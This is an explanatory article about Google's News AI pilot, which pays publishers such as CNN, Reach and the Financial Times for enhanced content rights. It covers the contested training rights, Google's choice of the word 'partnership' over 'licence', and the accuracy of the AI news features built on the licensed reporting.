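# Google's paid News AI pilot and its expansion to 400 publications, including CNN

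## What Google announced in October 2026 and how the pilot began

In the News AI pilot, Google pays news publishers for wider rights to their journalism and uses it to test new generative AI features. Google launched the pilot on 10 December 2025 with a small group of newspapers and news sites, including The Guardian, The Washington Post and Der Spiegel. On 15 October 2026, it announced that 400 publications had joined, including CNN, Axios and Forbes, but did not disclose how much it pays them. The contracts are secret, so public information about the pilot comes from short statements by Google and its partners and from press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources.

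The programme began at a tense time between Google and news publishers. Publishers have long depended on referral traffic (visits from links on other services, such as Google Search) for advertising income and new subscribers. An AI-written answer can satisfy readers so that they never click a link. In *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, written for the British trade magazine Press Gazette, Ponsford (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 many publishers were blaming such "zero-click" searches for sharp falls in their traffic. Google presents the pilot as a way to find out whether AI can bring news outlets more engaged readers.

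### The products and terms involved

Google News is a website and app that gathers headlines and links from many outlets and gives each participating publication its own page. Google placed the pilot's first experiments there. Three other Google products also appear often in coverage of the deals. AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary links in Google Search. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search in which AI-written answers replace the page of links. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the chatbot app built on them.

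An AI company can use a news article for training or for grounding. In training, the company uses text to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In grounding, the company fetches text when a user asks a question and gives it to the model to use in its answer. With grounding, even a model that finished training in June can answer from an October article within minutes of its publication. A publisher that permits one use has not necessarily permitted the other.

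### The announcement of 15 October 2026

Google announced the expansion in a short blog post, *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026), which began with the remark that people's information habits are changing quickly. Reuters, in a report that BNN Bloomberg ran as *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), put the number at "more than 400 publications globally". The 400 in Google's title is therefore a rounded figure, and no exact count is public.

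Google named only eight of those 400, which 石井 (2026) listed for Japanese readers in *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大*. Four have an international readership: CNN, the Financial Times, Forbes and Axios, an American news site known for very short articles. The other four are local or regional American organisations: The Post and Courier of Charleston, South Carolina; The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom; Oil City News in Wyoming; and Shaw Media, which owns local newspapers in Illinois. The programme was not running in Japan then.

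Reach, the British company that owns the Mirror and the Express, is also a partner, although 石井 does not name it. Its agreement became public two days earlier, on 13 October. The deal is part of the News AI pilot and covers the company's portfolio in the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Publishers in the programme grant Google what both sides call "enhanced content rights", and Google pays them and uses the material to build experimental AI features. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged paying for the "delivery and use" of content to develop new AI features. CNN (2026) announced its own multi-year partnership on the same day. In the network's press release, which a trade magazine reprinted as Editor and Publisher's *CNN announces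 AI partnership with Google*, an executive also speaks of compensation for the "delivery and use" of CNN's intellectual property. The match suggests that the phrase comes from the contracts or from wording the two companies agreed on, though neither has confirmed this.

According to 石井, Google was testing two features at the time of the announcement: AI-written overviews of articles, which appear on a publication's Google News page, and audio briefings that listeners can customise. Google promised clear attribution and direct links to the original articles, as it had at the launch ten months earlier.

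Google left out details that matter for judging the deals. Reuters reported no financial terms, and the programme's total cost, the price of a typical agreement and the way Google sets that price are not public. *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026) notes that CNN did not name the Google products that would use its reporting. CNN also did not say whether Google may train models on that reporting. Reach and Google gave neither the value nor the length of their agreement.

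### From about 20 outlets to 400 publications

The first public sign of the programme was a Bloomberg article of 22 July 2025, available on Bloomberg Law as *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025). Citing unnamed sources, it reported that Google was trying to recruit news organisations for an AI-related licensing project and planned to begin with about 20 national outlets. The figure of 20 came from one person, who worked at an outlet that Google had contacted. Google said only that it was exploring new kinds of partnership, and declined to discuss specific plans.

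Nearly five months later the plan became official. On 10 December 2025 two Google vice presidents, Robby Stein of Google Search and Jaffer Zaidi of news partnerships, announced the pilot in a blog post. Most of that post concerned other things, chiefly new ways of showing links in Search and in AI Mode; the pilot took up two paragraphs. Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, named nine first partners in eight countries:

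- Der Spiegel (Germany)
- El País (Spain)
- Folha de S. Paulo (Brazil)
- Infobae (Argentina)
- Kompas (Indonesia)
- The Guardian (United Kingdom)
- The Times of India (India)
- The Washington Examiner and The Washington Post (United States)

The list ended with "among others", so the number at launch was higher than nine. Google has never said whether it was close to the 20 in Bloomberg's report.

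In the December post, Stein and Zaidi wrote of a "commercial partnership program" and did not use the word "licensing", which Bloomberg's sources had used in July. They described Google's commercial partnerships in general as payment for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". (An API lets one company's computers fetch material automatically from another's.) Ponsford noticed the omission of "licensing" at once and contrasted it with the deals that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed with publishers. He observed that Google described the new arrangements as an extension of its existing partnerships, most of which fell under News Showcase, an older scheme that pays publishers for panels of articles in Google News.

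The distinction matters because a company that says it is buying a licence comes close to conceding that it needs one, and publishers were by then in open dispute with AI companies over whether they needed licences. Google's wording avoided that concession. The company has not explained the wording, so its motive can only be inferred.

The Financial Times was more open about its deal. On 11 February 2026 its chief executive, Jon Slade, told a conference in London that the newspaper had signed an agreement with Google "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects". He said the negotiation had been long and added, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." Tobitt (2026) reported the speech for Press Gazette in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, and wrote only that the deals were believed to involve cash payments. By October Google was stating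 openly that it paid.

At the same conference, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, said Google was testing different kinds of deal and that more would come "on a slightly more scaled approach, as well as more focused deals". This was the best public hint of the pilot's growth to 400 publications eight months later. In June, MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) reported that Google wanted broader permissions from publishers, including permission to train its models on their work. Nobody outside the deals knows how many of the October partners agreed to that.

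The public figures are too incomplete to calculate the pilot's growth rate. Google gave no total in December or February. Bloomberg's figure of 20 came from one source and was a planned number of national outlets, while the 400 includes local titles. The available records show only that the pilot grew a great deal in ten months and spread from large national and international outlets to small American newsrooms.

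Stein and Zaidi wrote that Google had signed commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries during the preceding few years. By comparison, the News AI pilot is still a fairly small part of Google's dealings with the media, although that total also includes organisations that publish no news.

The boundary between the pilot and those older partnerships has since become less clear. In December 2026, Google published a help page for publishers about the AI features in Google News. *Google News GAI Features* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the page lists three features, which are the article overviews, now called story previews, the audio briefings, and visual cards that present an article's main points in the Google News app. These features use licensed journalism from both the News AI pilot and News Showcase. The help page also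 refers to content that Google News "licenses", a word that did not appear in the launch post.

### What the figure of 400 counts

The number 400 refers to publications, meaning single titles such as the Manchester Evening News. A publisher is a company that owns one or more titles. News reports easily confuse the two. In Japan, for instance, *グーグルのNews AIパイロット、提携パブリッシャーが400社超に拡大 地域メディアもライセンス対象へ* (久遠, 2026) gave the total as more than 400 社, a word that normally counts companies. A reader of that headline would picture 400 separate firms, each with its own contract.

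The number of publications can be far higher than the number of companies, as Reach shows. The company has more than 120 brands, according to Decision Marketing's *Reach brings in GenAI tool to combat Google Overviews*. They include national newspapers such as the Mirror, the Express and the Daily Star, and city titles such as BelfastLive. Digiday's *'The Big Bang has happened'* also lists a celebrity magazine, OK!, and "dozens of regional sites". If Google counted 120 Reach titles towards its total, one company with one agreement would supply about 30 per cent of the pilot.

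That is only an illustration. The announcement of the Reach deal covers the company's British and Irish portfolio but, as Abu-Fadel noted, does not list the titles in it, and Google has not explained how it counts publications. Reach might contribute 120 publications to the total, or only a few dozen. Shaw Media's contribution is also unclear, though on a smaller scale, because Google's list names the company, which has many local papers.

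Eighteen participants were named publicly at launch, in February and in October: the nine first partners, the Financial Times, Reach, and the seven others on Google's October list. The rest of the 400 are either other titles belonging to those eighteen or publications whose participation these announcements did not mention. The number of companies under contract could therefore be far below 400, but it can't be calculated from outside. Multiplying a plausible fee for one large publisher by 400 will give a much too high estimate of the programme's cost.

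### Partners and programmes that are easy to confuse

The Financial Times had been a partner since February, so it was new only compared with the nine publications named in December 2025. Coverage of the October announcement nevertheless tended to present it as a new partner. 石井 listed it among the outlets that had just joined, Reuters reported that it was joining alongside Axios, and Schwartz also dated its arrival to the October expansion.

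The version of the Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg's site seems to name Skydance as a partner because the word "CNN" is missing. Its opening list of publishers that joined begins "Skydance’s, the Financial Times, Axios", while the page's title has the full phrase, "Skydance's CNN". Paramount Skydance is the entertainment company that became CNN's owner when it bought Warner Bros Discovery. Google's list, as 石井 gave it, includes CNN but not Skydance, and there is no sign of a separate Skydance agreement.

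Confusing the News AI pilot with a second Google programme, the AI contribution pilot, is a more serious mistake. In that trial, Google pays websites when their content contributes significantly to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. About 100 publishers take part, according to Editor and Publisher's *Google reportedly tests payments to publishers for AI search contributions*. The magazine took that figure from The Verge, which cited The Information.

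The News AI pilot and the AI contribution pilot are different programmes. In the News AI pilot, a publisher grants rights under a negotiated agreement, and the features that Google has described so far are in Google News. In the AI contribution pilot, payment depends on what a site's content adds to an answer in Google's search and chatbot products. Press reports often confuse the two, understandably, because both are called pilots, involve AI and pay publishers. Someone who reads about 100 publishers in one article and 400 publications in another might wrongly conclude that a single scheme had quadrupled. A publisher that joins one programme does not necessarily join the other. The announcement of the Reach deal, for example, does not mention AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, or whether Reach takes part in any other Google payment scheme.

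In the December 2025 post that announced the News AI pilot, Stein and Zaidi also announced a third set of agreements, with The Associated Press, the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the Indonesian agency Antara and the Brazilian newspaper Estadão. These four supply real-time information for answers in the Gemini app. Stein and Zaidi listed them separately from the pilot's partners and did not say that they were testing features in Google News.

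## What rights publishers grant to Google

Neither Google nor its partners have defined "enhanced content rights". Outsiders have to infer its meaning from the companies' other statements, the features Google is testing and one press report about the terms Google sought.

A publisher normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, so it can permit some uses of an article and refuse others. In most countries Google shows headlines and short extracts in Search without any contract, so "enhanced content rights" presumably let it do more than that. A publisher that was already in News Showcase also has an older contract, which covers panels of articles in Google News. Because "enhanced" is relative to what Google could already do, two publishers could both grant "enhanced content rights" and permit quite different uses.

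### From "display" to "use"

In December 2025, Stein and Zaidi used the phrase "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". By October 2026, Google was paying for "delivery and use", according to MediaPost. Both versions include delivery, but the later one replaces "display" with "use". A display right covers what readers see on Google's pages, while "use" can also cover work they don't see, such as generating ten versions of a summary to find the most accurate one. On its broadest reading, "use" also covers training AI models.

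The change in wording does not prove that the contracts changed. The December phrase referred to Google's commercial partnerships in general, and Stein and Zaidi introduced the pilot only in the next paragraph, whereas the October phrase referred to the pilot itself. Google may have been buying the same rights all along and described them more fully once the programme was larger.

"Develop" is also ambiguous because it covers two ways of building a feature. To build an audio briefing, for example, an engineer can give a finished model articles and instructions on tone and length, which leaves the model unchanged. The engineer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to improve its performance on the task. A publisher that agreed to the first method might object to the second.

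The partners' statements add little detail. Reuters, in the report on BNN Bloomberg's site, wrote that publishers would provide enhanced content rights, "allowing Google to develop new AI features", but gave no limits on those rights. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that CNN was granting "expanded rights". Sicurella (2026), in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, understood the deal as letting Google use more of CNN's journalism across its AI products, a broader range than Google News, though CNN had not named any of those products. CNN also said the agreement fitted an AI strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property". That might mean CNN refused to allow training, but CNN could equally have said it after allowing training for a good price.

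Reach said the programme would test new ways of delivering news content as well as experimental AI features, according to Abu-Fadel. Hayley Cochrane, who directs Google's news partnerships in the United Kingdom and Northern Europe, said only that Google would "pay for enhanced content rights" while it tested features and looked for ways to build engaged audiences. The Financial Times's chief executive came closest to naming a limit, referring in a conference speech to "a series of AI pilot projects". Permission for a series of projects sounds narrower than permission for AI development in general, but a remark in a speech is weak evidence of what a contract contains.

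### What Google could do with an article

The phrase could cover seven uses. In the table, "confirmed" means Google or a partner has said so publicly, and "reported" means the claim comes from an unnamed source.

| Use | What it requires technically | Status in the News AI pilot | When the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing more than a headline and snippet | A copy of the longer text or pictures on Google's servers | Confirmed for Google's commercial partnerships in general; the permitted length is unknown | Google can take the material down |
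| Summarising | A model that receives the article's text and writes a shorter version | Confirmed: Google is testing article overviews | Google can delete the summaries |
| Turning text into audio | A script, usually written by a model, and software that speaks it | Confirmed: Google is testing audio briefings | Google can withdraw the recordings |
| Receiving articles through a direct feed | An API that connects the publisher's system to Google's | Confirmed for commercial partnerships in general; unknown for each partner | The publisher can close the connection |
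| Using archives | Old articles in digital, searchable form | Unknown | Google can delete its copies |
| Grounding answers to users' questions | An index of articles and a system that searches it when a question arrives | Reported for Gemini in part; otherwise unknown | New answers stop drawing on the articles |
| Training models | Copies of many articles, which Google processes to adjust a model's parameters | Reported as possible; unconfirmed | The trained model keeps what it learned |

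The confirmed uses are the ones readers can see. Summaries appear on public pages, but a training run leaves no visible sign, so the gaps in the table partly reflect what outsiders can observe.

#### Display and direct feeds

The Google News app used to display longer passages of article text, which it took from publishers' RSS and Atom feeds, files that list a site's newest articles. Google later told publishers that it would stop and would send readers to their web pages instead. A publisher can thus deliver the full text of an article without Google displaying it, so a contract has to settle delivery and display separately.

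An API lets Google's computers request material directly from a publisher's system. Each article arrives as a labelled record with separate fields for the headline, author, date, text and pictures. Without an API, Google relies on a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them. The crawler has to separate the article from menus and advertisements, a paywall may block it, and it picks up corrections only when it revisits the page. Through an API, the publisher can send a correction or withdrawal within seconds. It can also end Google's access by cancelling the digital key that identifies Google's requests.

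An API may appeal to publishers commercially because it lets them sell material that a crawler cannot reach. Google maintains that it may lawfully train models on material that is publicly available on the web. A publisher that fully accepted this would still have subscriber-only articles, unpublished data and old files to sell. Schwartz reports that participating publishers share "enhanced or original content" with Google News, which could mean this kind of material, ordinary articles with extra labels, or pieces that a newsroom produces specially for Google.

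#### Audio

Google has not always thought it needed a contract to read news aloud. In a help page on changes to Google News, it told publishers that Google Assistant might use news from the web in its text-to-speech feature in the United States. A user could say "Play news about bitcoin" and hear parts of articles. Publishers that objected had to add a "nopagereadaloud" tag to their pages.

A conversational briefing needs a new script, which may combine articles from several outlets, whereas software that reads a passage aloud uses the journalist's own sentences. Copyright law in many countries treats adapting a work as a separate act from copying it. This gives Google a reason to ask for explicit permission for briefings, although it has not said that this is why it asked.

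#### Archives

Reach's chief executive, Piers North, listed its archives, "real-time reporting" and local knowledge among the things that make the company distinctive, and said it was pleased to work with companies that "recognise this value". He was promoting Reach, and neither Reach nor Google has said that the deal includes archives. Old articles would be of little use to a feature that summarises the day's news. They would be more useful for answering questions about the past. They would also be more useful for training AI models, because decades of edited text about British towns would be hard to find elsewhere.

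A publisher can grant only the rights it holds. A newspaper's archive contains freelance articles, agency copy and photographs, and many of the contracts for them predate AI models. An agreement that covers "the archive" may in practice cover only staff-written text.

#### Grounding

A grounding system turns the user's question into search queries, then prompts the model to answer from the passages they find. In *Explaining grounding*, Rijo (2026) contrasts such an answer, which is based on documents the system can point to, with one based on "the statistical residue of training". A grounded system can record which passage supports each part of the answer, which makes links and payments possible.

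The model produces an article overview in nearly the same way as a grounded answer, by writing from text it receives. The overview stays on a page devoted to the publication that supplied the article, while a grounded answer in AI Mode or Gemini can mix that publication's reporting with other sources and satisfy a reader who never chose the outlet.

Google pays for this second kind of grounding in a separate trial, the AI contribution pilot. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers can leave that trial at any time and that Google describes the model as using their material to ground responses. The two schemes would overlap if the News AI pilot contracts also covered answers in AI Overviews or AI Mode, but Google has not said whether they do.

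### The June 2026 report on training

The claim that Google wanted training rights comes from The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. On 25 June 2026, its reporter Ann Gehan wrote that Google was "tightening the screws on news publishers" as it pitched the pilot to them. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026), a summary of her report, Google was asking participating publishers for broad rights to use their content. These rights "could include" permission to train its AI models. Publishers that declined would eventually lose the annual fee they received for having their articles featured in Google News.

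The Information attributed this to one unnamed source. PYMNTS did not describe that person, who might have worked for Google, for a publisher negotiating with it, or for an adviser to either. A publisher's negotiator would know the terms on offer but would also benefit from publicity that made Google look harsh. The longer headline on PYMNTS's article adds "for AI Training" and omits "could", so anyone who saw only that headline would mistake a possible term for a fixed demand. MediaPost's June article about broader permissions appeared in the same period and probably drew on the same report, in which case it is not a second source.

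In response, a Google spokesperson told The Information that the company had been "expanding our partnerships through our News AI pilot program" and was exploring with publishers how AI could attract more engaged audiences. The statement, as PYMNTS quotes it, neither confirms nor denies that Google asked for training rights. That omission is weak evidence either way, because companies seldom discuss contract terms in public.

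The report also describes what Google was asking for in June, which may differ from what publishers signed. A large publisher with lawyers and rival offers could have had the clause removed, but a small newsroom that received a standard contract probably had less power to negotiate. Some of the 400 publications may therefore have allowed training while others did not.

Gehan described the offer to publishers as promotion in AI-written article overviews in Google News and in Gemini. Stein and Zaidi had mentioned only Google News when they described the pilot's features. If Gehan is right, the rights already extended in June to a general-purpose chatbot, and a promise about "Google News features" would not cover all the rights publishers had granted.

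Google may have several reasons to ask for a permission that it says the law already gives it. These reasons are plausible inferences. Google's legal argument covers publicly available pages, so it would still need an agreement to use paywalled articles and private archives. Copyright law also differs between countries, and the pilot runs in many of them. A signed permission would protect Google from a later lawsuit by the same publisher, however courts rule in other publishers' cases.

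### Why permission to train outlasts the contract

Every use in the table except training depends on a copy that Google can find and delete. Google takes the text off its pages when a display right expires, and removes the articles from the index when a grounding right expires, so later answers can't draw on them. If a publisher refuses the renewal terms, Google loses the material for these uses.

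During training, by contrast, the software repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. One article changes a vast number of parameters by tiny amounts, and other texts change the same parameters before and after it. The finished model contains no file of the article, so it would work exactly as before if Google deleted every copy it had received. Researchers have developed methods for weakening the influence of particular texts on a finished model, but the only sure way to remove it is to train a new model without them.

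The effect need not be permanent. AI companies replace their models often, and a contract could forbid Google from using a publisher's articles to train any model after a certain date. But a company can also train a new model partly on an old model's output, which passes on some of what the old model learned. A publisher that wanted to prevent this would need a clause covering it as well.

As a middle course, Google could fine-tune a small add-on for one feature, such as the audio briefings, keep it separate from the main Gemini models, and delete it when the contract ended. Editors' feedback is harder to contain. If editors rate the summaries of their own articles and Google uses the ratings to improve its models, the publisher's work has shaped those models even though no article entered the training data. A contract that permits "use" for developing features might allow this, but no partner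 has said whether its contract does.

The difference also affects bargaining. A model's stored knowledge ends at the date of its training data, so a publisher that sells grounding rights can still withhold new reporting the next year. Publishers have no such leverage with articles that a model has already been trained on. It would therefore be rational for a publisher to demand a large advance payment for training and accept regular payments for display. The published statements do not make clear whether any contract in the pilot prices the two separately.

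### Why Google says "partnership"

A licence permits something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid. Google denies that publishers can forbid it to train on the open web. Its June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, calls training on publicly available web data "legally protected", according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026). In March 2025, Google also urged the White House to support copyright exceptions that would let AI companies train on protected works that anyone can view online (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google relies on the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without consent.

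When American courts decide whether a use is fair, one factor they consider is harm to the market for the original work. If AI companies regularly buy training licences, a publisher can argue that a market for them exists and that unpaid training deprives it of a sale. If Google's announcements used the word "licence", publishers could cite them as evidence for that argument. Google's term, "commercial partnership", doesn't specify what the money buys. Google may have chosen it to avoid supporting the publishers' argument, but this is only an inference.

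Google's European announcements give the inference some support, because Google called the agreement a licence where a statute had created the publishers' right. In 2024 Google described its Extended News Previews, which pay for longer previews of articles in the European Union, as "a licensing program". Connal (2024) wrote in *Providing more data about news results in the EU* that the programme was part of Google's compliance with Article 15 of the European copyright directive, which gives press publishers a right over online services' use of their work beyond links and very short extracts.

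The pattern has exceptions. When Google announced the scheme that became News Showcase in June 2020, it called it a licensing programme, although regulators in France and Australia were then pressing it to pay. The Financial Times referred to licensing in February 2026, and Google did not publicly object. Reporters now use the word freely. 石井, summarising the October announcement, called the pilot a new kind of news licensing agreement, and MediaPost called it a licensing programme. Schwartz writes that Google News "licenses" content, but the word is outside the phrase quoted from Google's help page and may be Schwartz's own. Google may also use "partnership" simply because the agreements cover joint testing as well as rights, and the word describes them better.

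If a court did read the payments as an admission that Google needs permission, the 400 publications would gain little, because they already have contracts. The main beneficiaries would be the publishers and other website owners that Google does not pay. They could claim for past as well as future use, and American law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each registered work that a company wilfully infringed. Google would also have to negotiate with far more rights holders. Its European licensing agreements for previews alone covered more than 4,000 publications in 20 countries, by Connal's count.

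A court would probably not go that far based on the payments alone. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a 1994 case about a rap parody, the US Supreme Court held that a musician's request for permission did not count against a fair use claim, since the request might have been an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. Google could make the same argument about its contracts. The market argument is a greater danger to Google, and for that argument the prices in the contracts would matter more than what the contracts are called.

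The policy paper's approach could let Google pay for training without conceding that it must. Brooker quotes its recommendation that developers let site owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may fetch. Google's version of this control is Google-Extended. The paper adds that such controls "enable markets to work". On this view, Google may train by default, a publisher may opt out, and Google may then pay the publisher to opt back in. Google would be paying to lift a refusal it had chosen to respect, which would leave open whether the law requires it to pay for training.

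Publishers have reasons to doubt that this is a fair market. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that using an opt-out takes knowledge, technical skill and bargaining power that many creators lack. The file also works only if AI companies choose to obey it. Brooker cites an industry executive who said, without naming Google, that AI companies had ignored such signals and scraped one site more than 12 million times in three months. A publisher with a signed contract can at least enforce its terms in court, even if Google calls the contract a partnership.

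## The AI features built on licensed journalism

Google's December 2026 help page, "About Google News GAI features and publisher partnerships" (GAI stands for generative AI), covers story previews, audio briefings and multimedia article cards. All three show people part of an outlet's reporting before they reach its website.

### Story previews

Stein and Zaidi wrote that these AI-written overviews of articles would "give people more context before they click through". The overviews appear on a publication's landing page, which Google calls its "homepage within Google News". Publishers have little control over that page. In March 2025, Google switched to generating all such pages automatically and warned that some publications might not get one. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that with this change, publishers lost the ability to set their page's title, logo and custom sections.

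According to Schwartz, Google generates previews only from popular partner articles and shows them at the top of the landing page on the desktop web. Google has not disclosed how it measures popularity. In News Showcase, by contrast, a publisher's editors choose the articles for its panels.

Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, found an early example on 11 December 2025, the day after the launch, on The Washington Post's page. Gabe's description appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025). Together with the help page, it makes it possible to follow a Post article through the process:

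1. The Post publishes the article, and Google obtains the text.
2. If the article is popular enough, a model receives the text and writes an overview with key takeaways.
3. A reader opens the Post's page in Google News and finds a section called "Story previews", with a notice at the top that AI wrote them.
4. The reader reads the preview without leaving Google's site.
5. A prominent link leads to the full article on the Post's site.

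The reader may stop after the fourth step because the key takeaways may already have told them enough. With only a headline, they would have to click to learn more. The preview is free, but the Post has a paywall, so the link may lead to a request to subscribe. A good preview could persuade some readers to pay, while others may decide they don't need to.

The previews appear on an outlet's own page in Google News, which limits the damage they can do. A person who opens the Post's page has already chosen the Post, so the preview doesn't draw them away with a rival's version of the story. But the readers the Post could lose to the previews already like the paper, and those are the readers a newspaper most wants on its own site.

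PPC Land reports that search analyst Greg Sterling questioned whether the previews would lower click-through rates for participating outlets. Gabe answered such concerns by saying that the outlets were at least being paid. Computing's *Google launches pilot of AI-powered article overviews on select news* reports that Google acknowledges the feature may reduce click-through rates. Stein and Zaidi's post contains no such acknowledgement, so Computing may have inferred it from the payments.

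Outlets outside the pilot get no story previews on their pages, but Google may still summarise their reporting elsewhere. In July 2025 it added AI-written summaries to Discover, the feed of suggested articles in its search app. Computing describes these as recaps that cite several outlets and show their logos. Three months later Google added expandable previews of trending topics, first in the United States, South Korea and India. In *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025), Google said the previews made it easier to follow stories from "a wide range of publishers and creators". Both features launched before the News AI pilot existed, so membership can't have been a condition of inclusion at the time.

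### Audio briefings

The briefings are in the "Listen" tab of the Google News app. The technology site 9to5Google examined one on 17 December 2025 in *‘Google News Audio Briefing’ rolling out with new Listen tab on Android*. Two AI hosts discussed six stories in 13 minutes, after an introduction that described the briefing as "sourced from dozens of newsrooms".

Google has not explained in detail how it makes a briefing, which requires selecting stories, gathering articles about them and having a model write the script. 9to5Google compared the format to Audio Overviews, an earlier Google feature that turns documents into a discussion between two hosts. Stories in the December briefing averaged a little over two minutes, or roughly 300 words at an ordinary speaking pace. That is enough to cover the main facts of a short news report.

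While a story plays, listeners see its headline and a "See featured article" button. A second button opens Full Coverage, Google News's collection of articles from many outlets about the same event. Listeners can skip to the next subject, and the audio continues while they use other apps.

A listener has to return to the player and tap a button while the story is on, or find the story again later, to reach the publisher's site. Someone driving or cooking will probably do neither. Audio may therefore produce fewer visits per story than a written preview, although no published figures allow the comparison. Audio may also reach people who would never have read the article, and the publisher loses no visits from them.

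In March 2026 Google was working on transcripts for the audio briefings. Android Authority's *Google News could soon give you a convenient new way* (2026) describes a transcript button that its writers found in the app's code and activated. Google had not released the feature at the time and might never do so. A transcript would give people a written summary of several outlets' reporting, which they could read without opening any of the articles.

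The briefings launched as a test in the United States. Android Authority's *Google News now reads your headlines aloud, but there’s a catch* (2025) explained that people elsewhere could get them by changing the app's region setting. 9to5Google saw the tab on Android, and PhoneArena's *Extra, Extra, read all about it!* reported that it was coming to iPhones too. According to Schwartz, Google's December 2026 help page still lists the tab as offered only "where available".

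In August 2026 Google let Android users choose the topics of their briefings. Loew (2026) announced the change in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* and added that the pilot's publishers made "deeper dives into key stories" possible. A longer segment makes a publisher more prominent, but it also gives listeners more of the article's content.

The briefings also seem to use stories from outlets outside the pilot. Schwartz writes that they include deep dives and links to cited articles "when selected stories come from participating outlets", a condition that would be unnecessary if every story came from a partner. 9to5Google reported that the featured articles came from publications in the programme, so a segment may draw on another outlet's reporting while its main button leads to a partner's article. Other outlets can still appear in Full Coverage, and Google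 tells users who want more sources for an audio story to tap "See article links". It is unclear whether that list includes every article used for the script.

### Multimedia article cards

The cards appear in the app's "For You" feed, which Google personalises for each user. According to Schwartz, a card highlights an article's key reporting and shows visuals and generated infographics, along with the publisher's branding and a link. The publisher supplies the article and presumably the photographs. The model has to pick out the main points and turn some of them into a graphic. For example, it might take the amounts for schools, police and roads from an article about a city budget and draw them as a bar chart.

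The feed mixes many publications, so people may see cards from outlets they did not choose. The cards could therefore introduce a small newspaper to new readers, which a preview on the newspaper's own page is less likely to do. But a chart on a card looks as authoritative with one wrong figure as it does when correct, and many readers will assume the newspaper made it because the newspaper's branding is beside it.

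Less is known about the cards than about the other two features. They were not among the features 石井 listed in October 2026, so Google added them to its public list within the next two months. Schwartz says they are not new and links to earlier coverage of the "For You" feed, which suggests Google added licensed material and generated graphics to something that already existed. It is unclear from the published descriptions which countries the cards appear in or whether outlets outside the pilot can have them.

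### Evidence on accuracy

No independent test of the three features appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from similar systems, which rewrite an article they are given.

The Washington Post launched its own personalised AI podcasts in December 2025. Bailey Kattleman, a product executive at the Post, explained in OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) that one language model converts a story into a short audio script and a second checks the script for accuracy. Even with the source article and this check, the podcasts contained errors and invented quotations, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Google's briefings use a different system, and neither its launch post nor Schwartz's account of the help page mentions editors approving the output.

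A conversational format may add errors of its own, because hosts who react to each other need to say things that aren't in the article. In Straight Arrow News' *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, one woman who had tried such a tool said she was baffled by the things it added and still felt she had to check the original material. Hers is a single opinion, but a summary that a careful listener has to verify saves no time, and a count of factual errors would miss that problem.

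Google also uses AI to write headlines, and even text this short can misrepresent an article. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that Discover promoted a PCMag article under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite. Google responded that such lines are titles for trending topics. In a separate experiment in Search, Google replaced a headline from The Verge with one that a model had generated from text on the article page. These are examples that journalists noticed, so they don't provide an error rate.

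The large tests measured error rates on a different task, in which an AI system answers a question and has to find its own sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one with the BBC in 2025. According to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed roughly 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without seeing the assistants' names.

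The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing. Particle.news' *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds* reports sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for Perplexity and Copilot.

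That result has little bearing on story previews. Google knows which article a preview summarises and can attach the link without relying on the model, so the most common fault in Gemini's answers should rarely occur. The 20 per cent rate of accuracy errors is more relevant, but it covers all four assistants, and some of those errors occurred because an assistant found no current source.

A newer test produced much better results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a 2026 audit, asked six commercial chatbots about current news from six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 per cent. The EBU's journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure progress. The Stanford figures do show that Google's models had become fairly reliable on direct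 questions about the news.

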